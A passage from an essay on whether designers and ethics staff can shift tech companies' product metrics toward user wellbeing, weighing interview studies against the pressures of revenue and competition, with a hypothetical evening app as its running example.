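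All three arguments leave gaps. A product manager working on fairness said that if there is no near-term legal risk and a change clearly hurts the product's results, there is "virtually no way" to get it done. Small groups of users also lose out. An engineer wanted to promote better local content to encourage civic life, but the product team objected that this "little sliver of content" wouldn't help meet its main goals. The evening app's walking group would face the same objection.

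Managers can also use the quality argument to justify changes its supporters didn't intend. At one company, executives wanted to reduce all civic and political content because users would find the platform more entertaining without it. An integrity team had to explain that some of that content was valuable to society.

### The case that designers can change the goal

Companies do adopt new routines, but often slowly. Some of Ahlawat's interviewees began with optional reviews and had to beg product teams to attend. With leaders' support, the reviews later became a required step before release. Other interviewees agreed on joint targets with product teams, or built their measurements into tools that every engineer already used. OpenAI began letting behaviour problems block a launch only after it had overruled its testers on GPT-4o and the release had failed publicly.

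Designers see the whole product, which ethics staff often don't. Novak points out that even a junior designer has this view, because she has to work out where every button leads. She can show two leaders with conflicting targets, on the same screen, what their targets do to a user. Gupta likewise urges designers to ask which metrics define success for a model early on, before engineers have made the main decisions. Both are designers arguing for the importance of design, which is a reason to discount their confidence somewhat.

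Researchers can also link users' interests to results managers already want. *Follow the user meaningfully and product growth will follow* (2025), a case study by user researchers, pairs each measure of user experience with a business result, such as reliability with adoption, or unmet needs with revenue. For the evening app, researchers could argue that organisers will pay for people who turn up and enjoy themselves.

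Product managers can make some improvements without anyone's permission. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), based on 25 interviews and a survey of more than 300 people in product management, found that product managers could introduce team reviews and privacy standards without any incentive from the company. It concludes that these steps are worthwhile but not enough to make a large company's AI responsible.

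### The case that revenue and competition decide

The first objection is that this work is hard to sustain when money is short. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had lost their jobs before the study or soon after their interviews. Others said that product teams stopped cooperating once they came under pressure to ship. One interviewee, James, had three bosses during a three-month internship, which made it hard to build the relationships this work depends on. Product goals typically ran from two weeks to three months, which left little time to learn whether a feature was good for anyone in the long run.

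Speaking up can also harm the person who does it. Dave left an earlier job partly because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel launches, with no protection if they objected. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) warns that making ethics work more visible can give it legitimacy but also attract unwanted attention. *Identifying the Barriers to Human-Centered Design in the Workplace* (2024) acknowledges that individual designers have limited power and suggests that larger changes may have to come from above.

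Competition also limits the choices of managers and executives. Interviewees described managers racing to add generative AI to their products, sometimes keeping release dates secret from the staff who were supposed to check the products. An executive who accepts lower usage to benefit users has to explain the loss to investors while rivals report growth. Facebook chose a weaker demotion of objectionable posts because the stronger one reduced sessions, and more persuasive designers might not have changed that decision.

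Both studies of ethics staff probably miss some experiences. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. People with bad experiences may have been more eager to talk, or more afraid to. The interviewees had reason to blame others when their advice failed. Neither study could compare their accounts with what the companies released.

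Even so, the interviews suggest that the two cases apply to different decisions. Staff were often able to add a measurement or a review, and they got product changes approved when those also helped the business or met a legal requirement. They rarely succeeded when a change had a clear cost and no law required it. A designer at the evening app could therefore probably get the "well spent" question into the launch report. To get the walks released, she would need organisers who pay about 14 cents per person, or an executive willing to lose 2.5% of revenue and defend that loss every quarter.
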